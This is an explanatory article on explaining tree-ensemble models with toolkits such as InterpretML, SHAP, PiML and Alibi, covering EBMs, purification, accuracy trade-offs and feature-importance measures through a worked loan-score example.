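# Explaining tree ensembles with InterpretML and similar toolkits

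## What tree ensembles are and what explanation toolkits offer

A tree ensemble is a machine-learning model that makes each prediction by adding up or averaging the outputs of many decision trees. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees are the two common kinds. Both are standard choices for tabular data, where each row might be a loan applicant, patient or transaction and each column is a feature. A person can read any single tree, but an ensemble is hard to read because it may hold hundreds of trees and each prediction depends on all of them. Data scientists therefore use explanation toolkits, which are software packages that rank a model's features by importance, plot how its predictions change with a feature, break one prediction into contributions, or fit a simpler model in the ensemble's place. InterpretML, which Microsoft released in 2019, is one such toolkit, and it also trains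 models that people can read directly.

### From one tree to hundreds

A decision tree is a sequence of tests on a case's features. The first test might be whether a loan applicant has missed a payment. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tests and answers on the path to a leaf give the reason for its prediction. A training algorithm builds the tree greedily. It tries the possible splits of the training cases, keeps the one that makes outcomes most alike within each of the two groups, and repeats the search inside each group until the groups are small or the tree reaches a set depth.

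Single trees are unstable because a slightly different set of training cases can change a split near the top, which changes everything beneath it. The random forest, which Leo Breiman described in 2001, reduces this instability by averaging many trees. The algorithm trains each tree on a random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, and considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The trees therefore make different errors, some of which cancel in the average.

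Gradient boosting, which Jerome Friedman set out in the same year, grows its trees in sequence. The algorithm starts from a constant prediction, such as the mean outcome, and computes the error for each training case (the true value minus the prediction). It fits a small tree to these errors, adds a fraction of the tree's output to the running prediction, and repeats. Suppose the running prediction for one case is 2, the true value is 6, and a new tree puts the case in a leaf with the value 4. At a learning rate (the fraction added) of 0.1, the prediction moves to 2.4, leaving an error of 3.6 for later trees to reduce. (For outcomes other than plain numbers, the gradient of a loss function takes the place of the error.) A tree from the middle of the sequence means little by itself, since it corrects the errors left by earlier trees.

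A loan-risk score with just two trees is enough to show where the difficulty comes from. It uses three yes-or-no features: M is 1 if the applicant has missed payments, D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and H is 1 if the applicant has a short credit history. The payments tree has one test and gives 2 points if M is 1. The debt tree tests D and then, for applicants with high debt, H; it gives 4 points only if both are 1. A higher total means a riskier loan:

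score = 2M + 4DH

| Missed payments (M) | High debt (D) | Short history (H) | Payments tree | Debt tree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The eight combinations are equally common, so the mean score is 16/8 = 2. An applicant with all three features scores 6, which is 4 above the mean. The debt tree contains an interaction, which means the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A short history adds 4 points for applicants with high debt and nothing for the rest.

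This ensemble is easy to read, but merging its two trees into one already takes six leaves, because each of the payments tree's two leaves combines with each of the debt tree's three. Two trees with 64 leaves each can divide the cases into as many as 4,096 regions, and every further tree can multiply that number again. A large ensemble is also hard to read as separate trees. In a model of 500 trees, each six tests deep, a single prediction is the sum of 500 leaf values, reached through as many as 3,000 tests. The same feature is tested at dozens of different thresholds, in combination with different other features, and one tree may subtract points that another adds.

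If every tree had only one test, as the payments tree does, a reader could add up all the trees that test missed payments, then all those that test income, and end with one curve per feature, however many trees there were. Deeper trees prevent this because each leaf value belongs to a combination of features. *PiML Toolbox for Interpretable Machine Learning Model Development and Diagnostics* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) accordingly classifies boosted models with trees of depth one or two as interpretable.

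### Log odds

Many ensembles predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as default on a loan, and their trees' outputs often add up to the log odds of that outcome rather than its probability. If the probability of default is p, the odds are p/(1 − p) and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.5 gives log odds of 0, a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4 and log odds of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.2 gives log odds of about −1.39. Boosting programs add on this scale because a sum of tree outputs can be any number, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. A total s converts back to a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

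Equal contributions in log odds change the probability by unequal amounts. Adding 1 to the log odds raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.73, but raises 0.9 only to 0.96. The scale also differs between libraries. SHAP is an open-source Python package that computes feature attributions, which measure how much each feature contributed to a prediction. According to its documentation, the default attributions add up to log odds for a classifier from XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, but to probabilities for a random forest from scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library. Two SHAP bar charts can therefore look alike but be in different units. SHAP can also explain XGBoost's output as a probability if the user supplies background data, the cases that fill in for features treated as unknown. The loan score above is in plain points and needs no conversion.

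### What an explanation can cover, and where it comes from

A global explanation describes how a model behaves over a population of cases, while a local explanation accounts for its prediction in one case. InterpretML's *Getting Started* guide illustrates the difference with census data on income. A global display shows how the predicted chance of a high income varies with age, and may reveal bias by race or gender. A local display explains the prediction for one person.

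A global statement can be true on average without being true of any individual. In the loan example, applicants with high debt score 3 on average and applicants without it score 1, so high debt raises the average score by 2. Yet for any particular applicant it adds either 4 points or none, depending on credit history. O'Reilly's *Ideas on interpreting machine learning* warns more generally that global interpretations may be approximate or based on averages. A local explanation avoids the averaging, but it doesn't support conclusions about other applicants.

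A glassbox model has parts that can be read directly as its explanation. Examples include a linear regression, a small tree, and InterpretML's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which is a sum of one-feature and two-feature functions. For models that nobody can read directly, a separate method can compute a post-hoc explanation after training. InterpretML's *Glassbox Models* page describes glassbox explanations as exact and post-hoc explanations as generally approximate.

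A glassbox model's explanation is exact in the sense that it matches the model, so if the model has learned an error in the data, the explanation will include that error. Some post-hoc numbers are not estimates either. The SHAP documentation describes TreeSHAP, its algorithm for tree models, as exact, and the algorithm does compute its target quantity without sampling error. But that quantity is still a summary of the ensemble, and it relies on an assumption about how features depend on one another.

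Toolkits use the word "blackbox" for models that need post-hoc explanation, but it can describe a user's access to a model as much as the model itself. Sudjianto and colleagues built PiML, a Python toolkit, with bank model validation in mind. PiML takes in only the prediction function of a model trained outside it, so it treats every such model as a black box, even a linear regression.

### Model-agnostic and tree-specific methods

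Model-agnostic and tree-specific methods also differ in the access they require. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs. It changes some feature values, calls the model again and records how the prediction changes, so it works equally well on a forest, a neural network or a pipeline of several models. However, it requires many calls and often has some sampling error. A tree-specific method uses the splits and leaves directly. It can also use information that querying the model would not reveal. For example, one version of TreeSHAP needs no background data because it relies on the number of training cases that went down each path, which the tree libraries store in the model.

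TreeSHAP works only on tree models, but toolkits often list it beside model-agnostic methods. SHAP's *API Reference* lists `TreeExplainer`, the class that runs TreeSHAP, with explainers that accept any Python function. Sudjianto and colleagues classify SHAP as a whole as a model-agnostic tool. The extension package Interpret-Community has a "blackbox" explainer that automatically chooses among five SHAP explainers, including `TreeExplainer`, so a user may run a tree-specific method without knowing it.

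Other documentation is clearer. InterpretML calls its wrapper for the algorithm "tree specific" and keeps it in a module named "greybox". Seldon, the company behind the Alibi toolkit, labels the algorithm "whitebox" in its *TreeSHAP* guide.

Tree-specific explainers depend on the software that built the model, so calling them model-agnostic is misleading. The explainer has to reproduce exactly how a given library routes each case through its trees, including cases with missing values. SHAP's *Release notes* list two fixes involving missing values. In March 2025 the developers fixed incorrect attributions for missing data in tree models from newer scikit-learn versions. In May 2026 they corrected the GPU version of the explainer so that missing values follow the same branch as in the XGBoost model. A method that only calls the model's own prediction function avoids routing errors because it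 doesn't have to reproduce the routing.

### InterpretML

Harsha Nori, Samuel Jenkins, Paul Koch and Rich Caruana created InterpretML at Microsoft. In *InterpretML* (2019), the paper that introduced it, they described interpretability research as in its infancy, with many competing algorithms and no easy way to compare them. They responded by putting both glassbox models and blackbox explainers in one package with one interface. The code is free to use and modify under the MIT licence.

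The interface copies scikit-learn's, which most Python data scientists already know. A user trains a glassbox model with `fit`, requests an explanation with `explain_global` or `explain_local`, and draws it with `show`. For an existing random forest, the user hands the model and some data to an explainer and gets back an explanation object that the same `show` command draws. Besides the EBM, the glassbox side of InterpretML has linear and logistic regression, single decision trees and a piecewise linear method. The blackbox side has four explainers:

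- LIME, which fits a simple model around one case
- Kernel SHAP, which estimates attributions from repeated calls to the model
- partial dependence, which averages predictions with one feature set to a given value for every case
- Morris sensitivity analysis, which moves one input at a time and records how far the output shifts

A global display opens with a summary page that ranks the most important features, and a drop-down menu lets the user view each one. For an EBM trained on the income data, selecting age shows a curve that rises steeply between 20 and 50. The local display is a bar chart of contributions to one prediction. In Nori and colleagues' example, capital gains outweigh everything else. Passing several explanations to `show` displays them side by side, as the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *interpret* entry demonstrates with a logistic regression and a decision tree.

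Microsoft's *Creating AI glass boxes*, which announced the release, also suggested comparing methods to see whether they agree, as a guide to how far to trust them. This is sensible, but different toolkits can share the same code. Nori and colleagues made it a design principle to use reference implementations wherever they could, so InterpretML's tree-specific wrapper passes the work to the SHAP package. Alibi's version builds on that package too, so matching TreeSHAP values from all three don't independently confirm one another. Agreement between TreeSHAP and a method that works differently, such as partial dependence, would be better evidence, although the two don't measure quite the same thing.

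InterpretML version 0.7.7, released on 14 March 2026, added support for Python 3.14 and made EBM predictions faster, especially for single cases (NewReleases, *interpretml/interpret v0.7.7*, 2026). Version 0.7.8 followed three days later and was still the newest in May 2026, when piwheels last updated the list on its *interpret-core* page. Jenkins, Nori and colleagues also maintain a version for the statistical language R (*interpret*, 2026).

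### Other toolkits for tree ensembles

SHAP, DALEX, PiML and Alibi overlap with InterpretML and with one another, and many projects use more than one. For someone who already has a trained forest or boosted model, they differ mainly in how much they use the model's tree structure.

| Toolkit | What it offers for a tree ensemble | Worth knowing before choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Attributions and pairwise interaction values for XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, PySpark and most scikit-learn tree models | Units depend on the model: log odds for some, probabilities for others |
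| DALEX | Model-agnostic explanations, with interactive displays and fairness checks | Applies to other kinds of model as well as trees |
| PiML | Feature rankings, effect curves, LIME and SHAP, plus tests of the model's weak spots | Reserves its model-specific displays for interpretable models trained inside it |
| Alibi | TreeSHAP attributions and interaction values, with a feature ranking computed from them | Relies on the SHAP package for the computation |

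SHAP is the natural starting point for attributions, since other toolkits call it. It can break down a model's error as well as its prediction, which helps find the features that make particular predictions go wrong. Programmers often encode a category such as occupation as many yes-or-no columns, and Alibi can combine those columns' attributions into one number. Alibi also warns users whose background data exceed 1,000 cases, because computing time grows with every case. Seldon recommends trying several ways of choosing those cases before using the explanations in practice, because the choice changes the attributions.

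PiML has the widest scope of the four. By the end of 2023 it offered nine kinds of interpretable model, including EBMs and shallow boosted trees, and a set of diagnostic tests that work on any model. These tests find regions of the data where errors are large, measure how much predictions worsen when the inputs are noisy or the population shifts, and compare outcomes between groups. Attribution methods don't test for any of these problems, since they break down a prediction whether or not it is accurate.

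In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) divide the work of building a model into parts that include the data, the set-up of the analysis, the learning process, the model's output and its quality. They argue that most explanation methods deal only with the output, and that this becomes a problem when engineers hand a model over. The engineers deliver a ranked list of influential features and consider the model explained, but the people who have to act on the predictions want to know whether the data are reliable and what would happen to a prediction if they changed something.

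## Choosing between a readable model and an explained ensemble

If a glassbox model trained on the same data predicts about as well as a tree ensemble, a modeller can use it instead and avoid post-hoc explanations. Glassbox models closely related to tree ensembles include InterpretML's Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) and ordinary boosted models whose trees are so shallow that a program can rewrite their sum as curves and small tables. The choice depends on how much less accurate these models are than the ensemble, and on whether people can still read them when the features are numerous or overlap.

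### How an EBM works

An EBM is a generalized additive model, a type that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

E[y] is the expected outcome for a case, and β₀ is a constant that every case shares. Each f_i is a shape function, the curve that gives a feature's contribution at each of its values. Each f_ij is the interaction of a selected pair of features. The link function g sets the scale, leaving a numeric outcome unchanged and turning a probability into log odds. If every f_i were a straight line and there were no f_ij terms, the formula would be an ordinary linear or logistic regression.

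The curves come from boosted trees, which InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine* page describes as restricted to one feature at a time. Training goes through these steps:

1. The program sorts each feature's values into bins, usually a few hundred at most, and the trees can split only at the edges of bins.
2. It fits a small tree to the current errors using the first feature alone, adds a small fraction of that tree to the feature's curve, and moves to the next feature. After the last feature it starts again, for thousands of rounds.
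3. It then holds the curves fixed, looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors, and boosts a function for each of the best pairs.
4. It repeats the training on different random subsamples of the cases, known as outer bags, and averages the resulting functions to make them more stable.
5. It stores each function as a lookup table with one value per bin (or per pair of bins). To make a prediction, the model looks up one value in each table and adds them to the constant.

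The loan example from the previous section used the formula score = 2M + 4DH. Each feature is either 0 or 1, so each curve has only two points. Boosting starts from the mean score of 2. Applicants with missed payments average 3 and the rest average 1, so the first tree on M has leaves of +1 and −1. At a learning rate of 0.01, the program moves the M curve to +0.01 and −0.01. It then finds the same gap for high debt and for short history, and moves those curves by the same amount. On the next round, each gap is 1% smaller. After 500 rounds, all three curves are at about +0.99 and −0.99, close to their final values of +1 and −1.

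The learning rate matters when features are correlated. Suppose high debt and a short history always occurred together. If the program took full steps, it would credit their joint effect entirely to whichever feature it visited first. With tiny steps, it alternates between the two features as it reduces the same error, so each ends up with about half of the credit, almost regardless of their order. However, the even split comes from the training procedure, because such data can't show which feature is responsible.

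Once the three curves stop changing, their total is still off by 1 point for every applicant. The score is 1 point above the total when D and H are equal and 1 point below it when they differ. The EBM finds such patterns with an algorithm that Yin Lou and colleagues published in 2013. The algorithm splits each feature of a pair once and checks how much of the error the four resulting groups explain. The groups for D and H explain all of it, but for M and D the errors average zero in every group, so the EBM leaves that pair out.

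InterpretML's developers have changed the procedure since 2019. According to the project's *Releases* page, in 2023 they added an option to boost the feature with the largest expected gain instead of always following the rotation. In early 2024 they turned on smoothing of the curves by default and raised the maximum number of rounds from 5,000 to 25,000.

### The loan score in readable form

The finished model of the loan score is the constant 2 plus four terms, each worth +1 or −1. The terms for M, D and H are +1 when the applicant has the feature. The pair term is +1 when D and H are equal.

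| Applicant | M term | D term | H term | DH term | Score | Score without the pair term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| High debt only | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| High debt and short history | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three features | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 6 | 5 |

Without the pair term, the model has only one curve per feature, so it has to give every applicant the average effect of high debt, 2 points. The additive model with the smallest squared error is therefore wrong by 1 point for each of the eight combinations of features. For example, it predicts 5 for the applicant with all three features, who should score 6.

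Because of the pair term, the debt curve read alone also gives the wrong change in score for every applicant, even though the model is a glassbox. The curve rises by 2 points between low and high debt. With a short history the pair term rises by another 2, so the score rises by 4, and with a long history the pair term falls by 2, so the score doesn't change.

### Purification

A function of M worth 0 or 2, plus a pair function worth 4 when D and H are both 1, would give the same scores without separate curves for debt and history. But a reader of this version would conclude that debt has no effect of its own. A model with pair terms therefore needs a rule for dividing effects between the curves and the pairs.

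Purification is such a rule. It moves everything that one feature can explain alone into that feature's curve, and the pair function keeps only the remainder. In the result, each curve averages zero, and so does each row and column of each pair table. Statisticians call this decomposition functional ANOVA (analysis of variance). Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*, describe an algorithm that repeatedly subtracts averages from a pair table and adds them to the curves. The debt tree needs only one pass:

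| Step | D=0, H=0 | D=0, H=1 | D=1, H=0 | D=1, H=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debt tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Subtract the average for each value of H | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Subtract the average for each value of D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

The H curve takes the averages for H, 0 and 2, and the D curve takes the averages for D, −1 and 1. Centring the H curve changes its values to −1 and +1 and moves 1 point into the constant. The payments tree adds another point to the constant in the same way, so the readable form is 2 plus four terms.

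These averages assume that all combinations are equally common, which is rarely true of real data. A weighted version of the algorithm counts each cell by its share of the cases. Suppose that 40% of applicants have both high debt and a short history, 40% have neither, 10% have only high debt, and 10% have only a short history, with missed payments still split evenly. The curves stay at +1 and −1, but the constant becomes 2.6, and the pair term becomes +0.4 when D and H are equal and −1.6 when they differ. The applicant with all three features still scores 6 because the model hasn't changed. A purified curve depends on the population as well as the model, so two teams that purify the same model on different customers can publish different curves and both be correct.

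### Boosted trees of depth two

In a tree of depth two, the path to a leaf tests at most two features, so each leaf value belongs to one feature or one pair. Yang and colleagues use this fact to rewrite a whole boosted model. Their program adds every one-feature leaf to that feature's curve and every two-feature leaf to that pair's table, and then purifies the tables. The rewritten model always gives the same prediction as the original trees. With 8 features there are at most 8 curves and 28 pair tables, even if the model has 3,000 trees.

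A modeller can therefore get an additive model from XGBoost by changing one setting, the maximum depth. Its formula has the same form as an EBM's, but the training differs. An EBM fits its curves first and its pairs afterwards, while ordinary boosting takes whichever split reduces the error most. To see what depth is worth, Yang and colleagues trained XGBoost at several depths and compared it with an EBM, averaging over ten random splits of each dataset:

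| Model | Simulated equation (error) | Simulated credit approvals (AUC) | Hourly bike rentals (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, depth 1 | 1.423 | 0.745 | 0.662 |
| XGBoost, depth 2 | 0.509 | 0.754 | 0.413 |
| XGBoost, depth 3 | 0.571 | 0.754 | 0.401 |
| XGBoost, depth 5 | 0.693 | 0.753 | 0.395 |
| EBM | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.417 |

(The errors are root-mean-square errors on test data, so lower is better. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so higher is better.)

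The simulated equation contains one pair and no larger interactions, so deeper trees only fit noise there. On the credit data, trees of depth two do as well as deeper ones. On the bike rental data, single-feature curves do badly, adding pairs removes most of the excess error, and going from depth two to depth five lowers the error by about another 4%. The owner of the data can measure this gain before deciding whether it justifies a model that nobody can read directly.

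An exact rewriting can still have many terms. For the simulated equation, the depth-two model had 10 curves and about 45 pair tables, though 5 curves and one pair would have been enough. The EBM used only about 5 pairs. Yang and colleagues then pruned the depth-two model to the terms that mattered, which also lowered its test error to about 0.425. Pruning makes a new model, so its accuracy has to be measured again. A pruned depth-three model for the bike data still had 91 terms, 46 of them three-way interactions. For interactions among four or more features, the tables are so large that purification is difficult and sometimes impossible.

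Boosting programs can also force a curve to move in only one direction, so that, for example, a higher income never lowers a credit score. Yang and colleagues constrained two features of the credit model this way and limited the number of bins, and the model's AUC stayed at about 0.754. InterpretML has offered the same constraint for EBMs since March 2024, although its developers still prefer to adjust the curves after training. Yang and colleagues count the constraint as an advantage over the EBM, but their statement that EBM curves can only be adjusted after training is out of date.

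### How certain the curves are

A curve drawn as a single line doesn't show how much it would change if the model were retrained on new data. The usual way to estimate this is the bootstrap, which retrains the model on many resampled copies of the data and measures the spread. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a faster method, supported by a proof, in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*.

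They changed the boosting step. A standard EBM adds each new tree to the sum of the earlier ones. In their version, each curve is a moving average of all its trees so far:

new curve = ((b − 1)/b) × old curve + (λ/b) × new tree

Here b is the round number and λ is the learning rate. The averaging makes the curve settle at a known limit, a form of kernel ridge regression, in which each predicted value is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. Such sums are approximately normally distributed in large samples, so the weights and the noise in the data determine the width of a 95% confidence interval. In the simplest version, the curve settles at λ/(1 + λ) of its true height, and the program scales it back up. When λ is 1, this fraction is half.

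The proof needs assumptions about correlated features. The simplest version requires either that the features carry almost separate information or that the learning rate be very small. A second version computes the errors for each feature without that feature's own earlier trees, and it requires only that no two features produce nearly the same smoothing of the data.

Fang and colleagues tested this second version on simulated additive data with 1,000 cases and between 5 and 20 features. Their nominal 95% intervals for the overall prediction contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals from bootstrapping a standard EBM were far too narrow, so they contained it only 29% to 51% of the time. At 20 features, the bootstrap intervals had an average width of 0.8, compared with 3.9 for the new method. The new method was also faster, taking 12 seconds compared with 43 for bootstrapping.

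The modified model gave better intervals but predicted less accurately than the standard EBM. Its error was 0.66 against 0.51 with 5 features, and 1.00 against 0.58 with 20. The intervals apply only to the modified model, not to the curves of an EBM trained in the ordinary way. The theory covers numeric outcomes and single-feature curves. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes and pair terms for later work, so a lender who predicts default can't use the method yet. Even so, the bootstrap result is a reason to distrust narrow error bands on EBM plots.

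### What readability costs in accuracy

When Nori and colleagues introduced InterpretML in 2019, they compared the EBM with four other models on five classification datasets. The EBM had or tied for the highest AUC on four of them. But every model ran with its default settings, and the smallest dataset had only 303 patients. On credit-card fraud, LightGBM (another boosting program) had an AUC of 0.685 while logistic regression had 0.979, which suggests that LightGBM's defaults failed on that dataset.

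Newer benchmarks tune the competitors. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets by hand from 1,053 and ran most models with 200 random settings as well as the defaults. Their leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000, and a lead of 400 points means that a model should win on about 91% of datasets. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the leaderboard as it stood in October 2026:

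| Model | All datasets, default settings | All datasets, tuned and combined | 13 regression datasets, tuned and combined | 38 classification datasets, tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 1,192 | 1,254 | 1,150 | 1,302 |
| LightGBM | 1,184 | 1,411 | 1,515 | 1,416 |
| XGBoost | 1,209 | 1,359 | 1,444 | 1,365 |
| CatBoost | 1,361 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 1,400 |
| Random forest | 1,000 | 1,173 | 1,183 | 1,185 |

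("Tuned and combined" means a weighted average of the same model under several settings.)

With default settings, the EBM performs about as well as LightGBM and XGBoost, much as it did in 2019. Tuning raises LightGBM's rating by 227 points and the EBM's by 63. After tuning, the ratings imply that LightGBM beats the EBM on about 66% of classification datasets and 89% of regression datasets. In regression, the EBM also rates slightly below the random forest, though that ranking is uncertain because it is based on only 13 datasets. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a weighted average of several, has an overall rating of 1,220, compared with 1,368 for a single tuned LightGBM.

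Elo counts wins but ignores their size. The leaderboard also measures how much lower the best method's error is than each model's on every dataset. On average, it is 20.6% lower than the EBM's and 17.1% lower than LightGBM's, so choosing an EBM over a tuned boosted model typically loses a modest amount of accuracy. The gap is larger in regression, where the figures are 16.4% and 10.6%.

The EBM also takes longer to train, but it predicts quickly. In Erickson and colleagues' tests with default settings, it took a median of 4.7 seconds to train per 1,000 cases, compared with 2.0 for LightGBM, and 0.04 seconds to predict, compared with 0.14. Better settings can shorten training. In *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) cut training time on census income data from 240 seconds to 26 with no loss of AUC.

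Boosted trees are no longer the most accurate choice on this benchmark either. Tabular foundation models rank highest. These are neural networks pretrained on many tables, and they predict for a new table by taking its labelled rows as input. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, rates 1,957, more than 500 points above tuned LightGBM. A team that cares only about accuracy might therefore skip tree ensembles, and then it couldn't use tree-specific explanations. Choosing an ensemble now has to be justified partly by something other than accuracy, such as the software a company already runs.

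*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression (a search for a formula that fits the data) consistently performed best. In classification, no method was reliably best, and the measured characteristics of a dataset didn't predict which would do best. A modeller with a yes-or-no outcome should therefore try several readable models, including logistic regression, before deciding that readable models are too inaccurate.

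Billa and colleagues also cite a comparison of generalized additive models by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. TabArena's results fit only a narrower conclusion, that the trade-off is often small in classification and harder to avoid in regression.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in a 2019 essay, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is right for 90% of cases, the person relying on it may not know which 10% it gets wrong.

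This argument applies well to depth-two ensembles. They can be rewritten exactly, which gives an explanation that matches the model everywhere and makes the trees redundant. Deep ensembles are harder to fit to the argument, because the contributions that TreeSHAP computes for one applicant add up exactly to the prediction and so aren't wrong in the way that a poor imitation of the model would be. But they don't show what the model would predict if that applicant paid off a debt, so the better criticism of such explanations is that they are incomplete.

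Rudin's other main claim is that people rarely need a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning (2021)*, which Rudin wrote with several colleagues, argues that interpretable models are not generally less accurate, and that most algorithms perform about equally well on tabular data. The proposed reason is the Rashomon effect, Breiman's term for many different models fitting the same data about equally well. If many models fit well, at least one of them is probably simple. But this doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for a given dataset or that anyone will find it.

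The TabArena ratings count against the claim that algorithms perform about equally well, at least for regression. But Rudin and colleagues expect a team to revise its data and model repeatedly, and a readable model makes faults visible, as when an additive model of pneumonia deaths exposed a misleading pattern in hospital records. TabArena gives every model the same fixed data, so it can't measure what a team gains from seeing a mistake and correcting it. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that building better features could change the ranking.

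Other researchers reply that how much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the task. *Explainable AI (XAI) (2021)*, a survey, accepts that complex models aren't always more accurate, but says they can be when the true relationship is complex and there are enough well-spread data to learn it. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning (2025)* describes two studies. In one, Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 drug-research tasks and found random forests the most accurate, with a limited loss of accuracy from choosing a readable model. The other, on public policy tasks, found no direct trade-off, but also that the interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain. This last finding challenges the assumption, made by Rudin and most of the field, that people understand a model if its parts are readable.

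Higher-order interactions are the clearest reason an additive model fails. Suppose the lender's true score were 8 for applicants with all three features and 0 for everyone else. The best model with single features and pairs would give those applicants 7 and be wrong by 1 point for every other combination too. An EBM can include three-way terms, but InterpretML's global display doesn't draw them. Fang and colleagues found the same limit in real data on wine quality, obesity and air quality, where EBMs and their own variant beat a linear model but did worse than tuned random forests and boosted trees.

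Large numbers of features create a different problem. With 30 features there are 435 possible pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950. Each curve or table is still exact and readable, but few people will read hundreds of them, and a reader who studies only the ten largest has an incomplete explanation of the kind that Rudin criticises. Limiting the number of pairs helps but makes the model somewhat less accurate. Experiments with people are needed to find out how many terms a reader can use.

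Correlated features make an EBM's curves harder to interpret without necessarily hurting its predictions. If high debt and a short history always occur together, a model can give 4 points to debt, 4 to history or 2 to each, and each applicant's score is the same in all three cases. Because an EBM learns in tiny steps, it splits the points evenly. A reader might then conclude that debt adds 2 points when its real effect is 4 points or none. This is a serious objection to using an EBM to learn how each feature affects the real outcome, but it isn't a reason to prefer the ensemble, because post-hoc attributions also have to divide credit between correlated features and rely on their own assumptions to do so.

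The comparison by depth is an easy way to choose for a particular dataset. A modeller can train boosted trees at depths one, two, three and five, tune each of them properly, add an EBM, and compare their errors on test data. If the error levels off at depth two, as it did for the credit approvals, there is little reason to keep a deeper ensemble and explain it afterwards. If it keeps falling, as it did for the bike rentals, the modeller knows how much accuracy a readable model would lose and can weigh that against the harm a wrong or incomplete explanation could do. In lending or medicine, that harm can be serious enough to justify giving up a few percent of accuracy.

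## Summarising the whole model with feature rankings and effect curves

If deep trees predict well enough to keep, analysts have to summarise them after training, usually with a feature ranking and effect curves. An effect curve looks like an EBM's shape function, but it describes the ensemble's average behaviour and is not part of the model.

### Split count, gain and permutation importance

Split count is the number of times the trees split on a feature. It is easy to compute, but it gives a split of thousands of cases the same weight as a split of five.

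Total gain weights each split by how much it improved the fit. The program needs a measure of impurity, meaning how mixed the outcomes in a group are. For numeric outcomes this is usually the variance. For categories it is often the Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares, so a half-and-half group has an impurity of 0.5 and a 90–10 group has 0.18. Each split then earns:

reduction = w × I(parent) − w_left × I(left) − w_right × I(right)

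Here I is the impurity of a group and w is the share of all training cases that reach it. The program adds up a feature's reductions within each tree and combines the totals across the ensemble. The result, also called Gini importance or impurity importance, measures how much the feature helped the trees fit their training data.

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced along with the random forest, uses prediction errors instead of splits. The program measures the model's error on a set of cases, shuffles one column so that each case gets another case's value, and measures the error again. The increase is the feature's importance, and it shows how much worse this model would predict if the column were noise. The model should not have trained on these cases, because a column can seem important when the model has only memorised its noise. In a random forest, each tree's random sample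 leaves out about a third of the training cases, and these out-of-bag cases can be used to measure the error.

Suppose the true outcomes in the loan example equal the model's score, 2M + 4DH, so the model starts with no error. Redrawing M at random changes it for half the applicants and moves their predictions by 2 points, so the mean squared error rises by 4 × 1/2 = 2. Redrawing D also changes it for half the applicants, but the predictions change only for those with a short history. A quarter of all predictions are then wrong by 4 points, and the error rises by 16 × 1/4 = 4. Redrawing H also raises the error by 4.

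| Feature | Split count | Total gain | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (M) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| High debt (D) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Short history (H) | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The gains add up to 4, the variance of the outcomes. But D and H have identical roles in the formula, and H has the higher gain only because the debt tree tests D first. If the tree tested H first, the two gains would swap.

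Permutation importance gives D and H the same importance, but its values cannot be read as shares of a total. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove that for a perfect model and squared error, permutation importance equals twice the total index. With independent features, that index is the variance that remains on average once every other feature is known. The indices here are 1, 2 and 2, which add up to 5, more than the variance of 4, because the interaction is counted for both D and H.

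A chart headed "feature importance" may show any of these measures. XGBoost's `get_score` function counts splits unless the user asks for gain, according to the library's *Python API Reference*. LightGBM's R function lists both gain and split frequency, and scikit-learn's forests report impurity reduction by default.

### Why gain favours features with many values

The training algorithm can split a yes-or-no feature in only one place, but it can split an income column with 1,000 different values in 999 places. Even if neither feature is related to the outcome, the best of those 999 splits will usually separate the training outcomes a little by luck. This raises income's gain, because the program computes gain on the same cases it used to pick the split.

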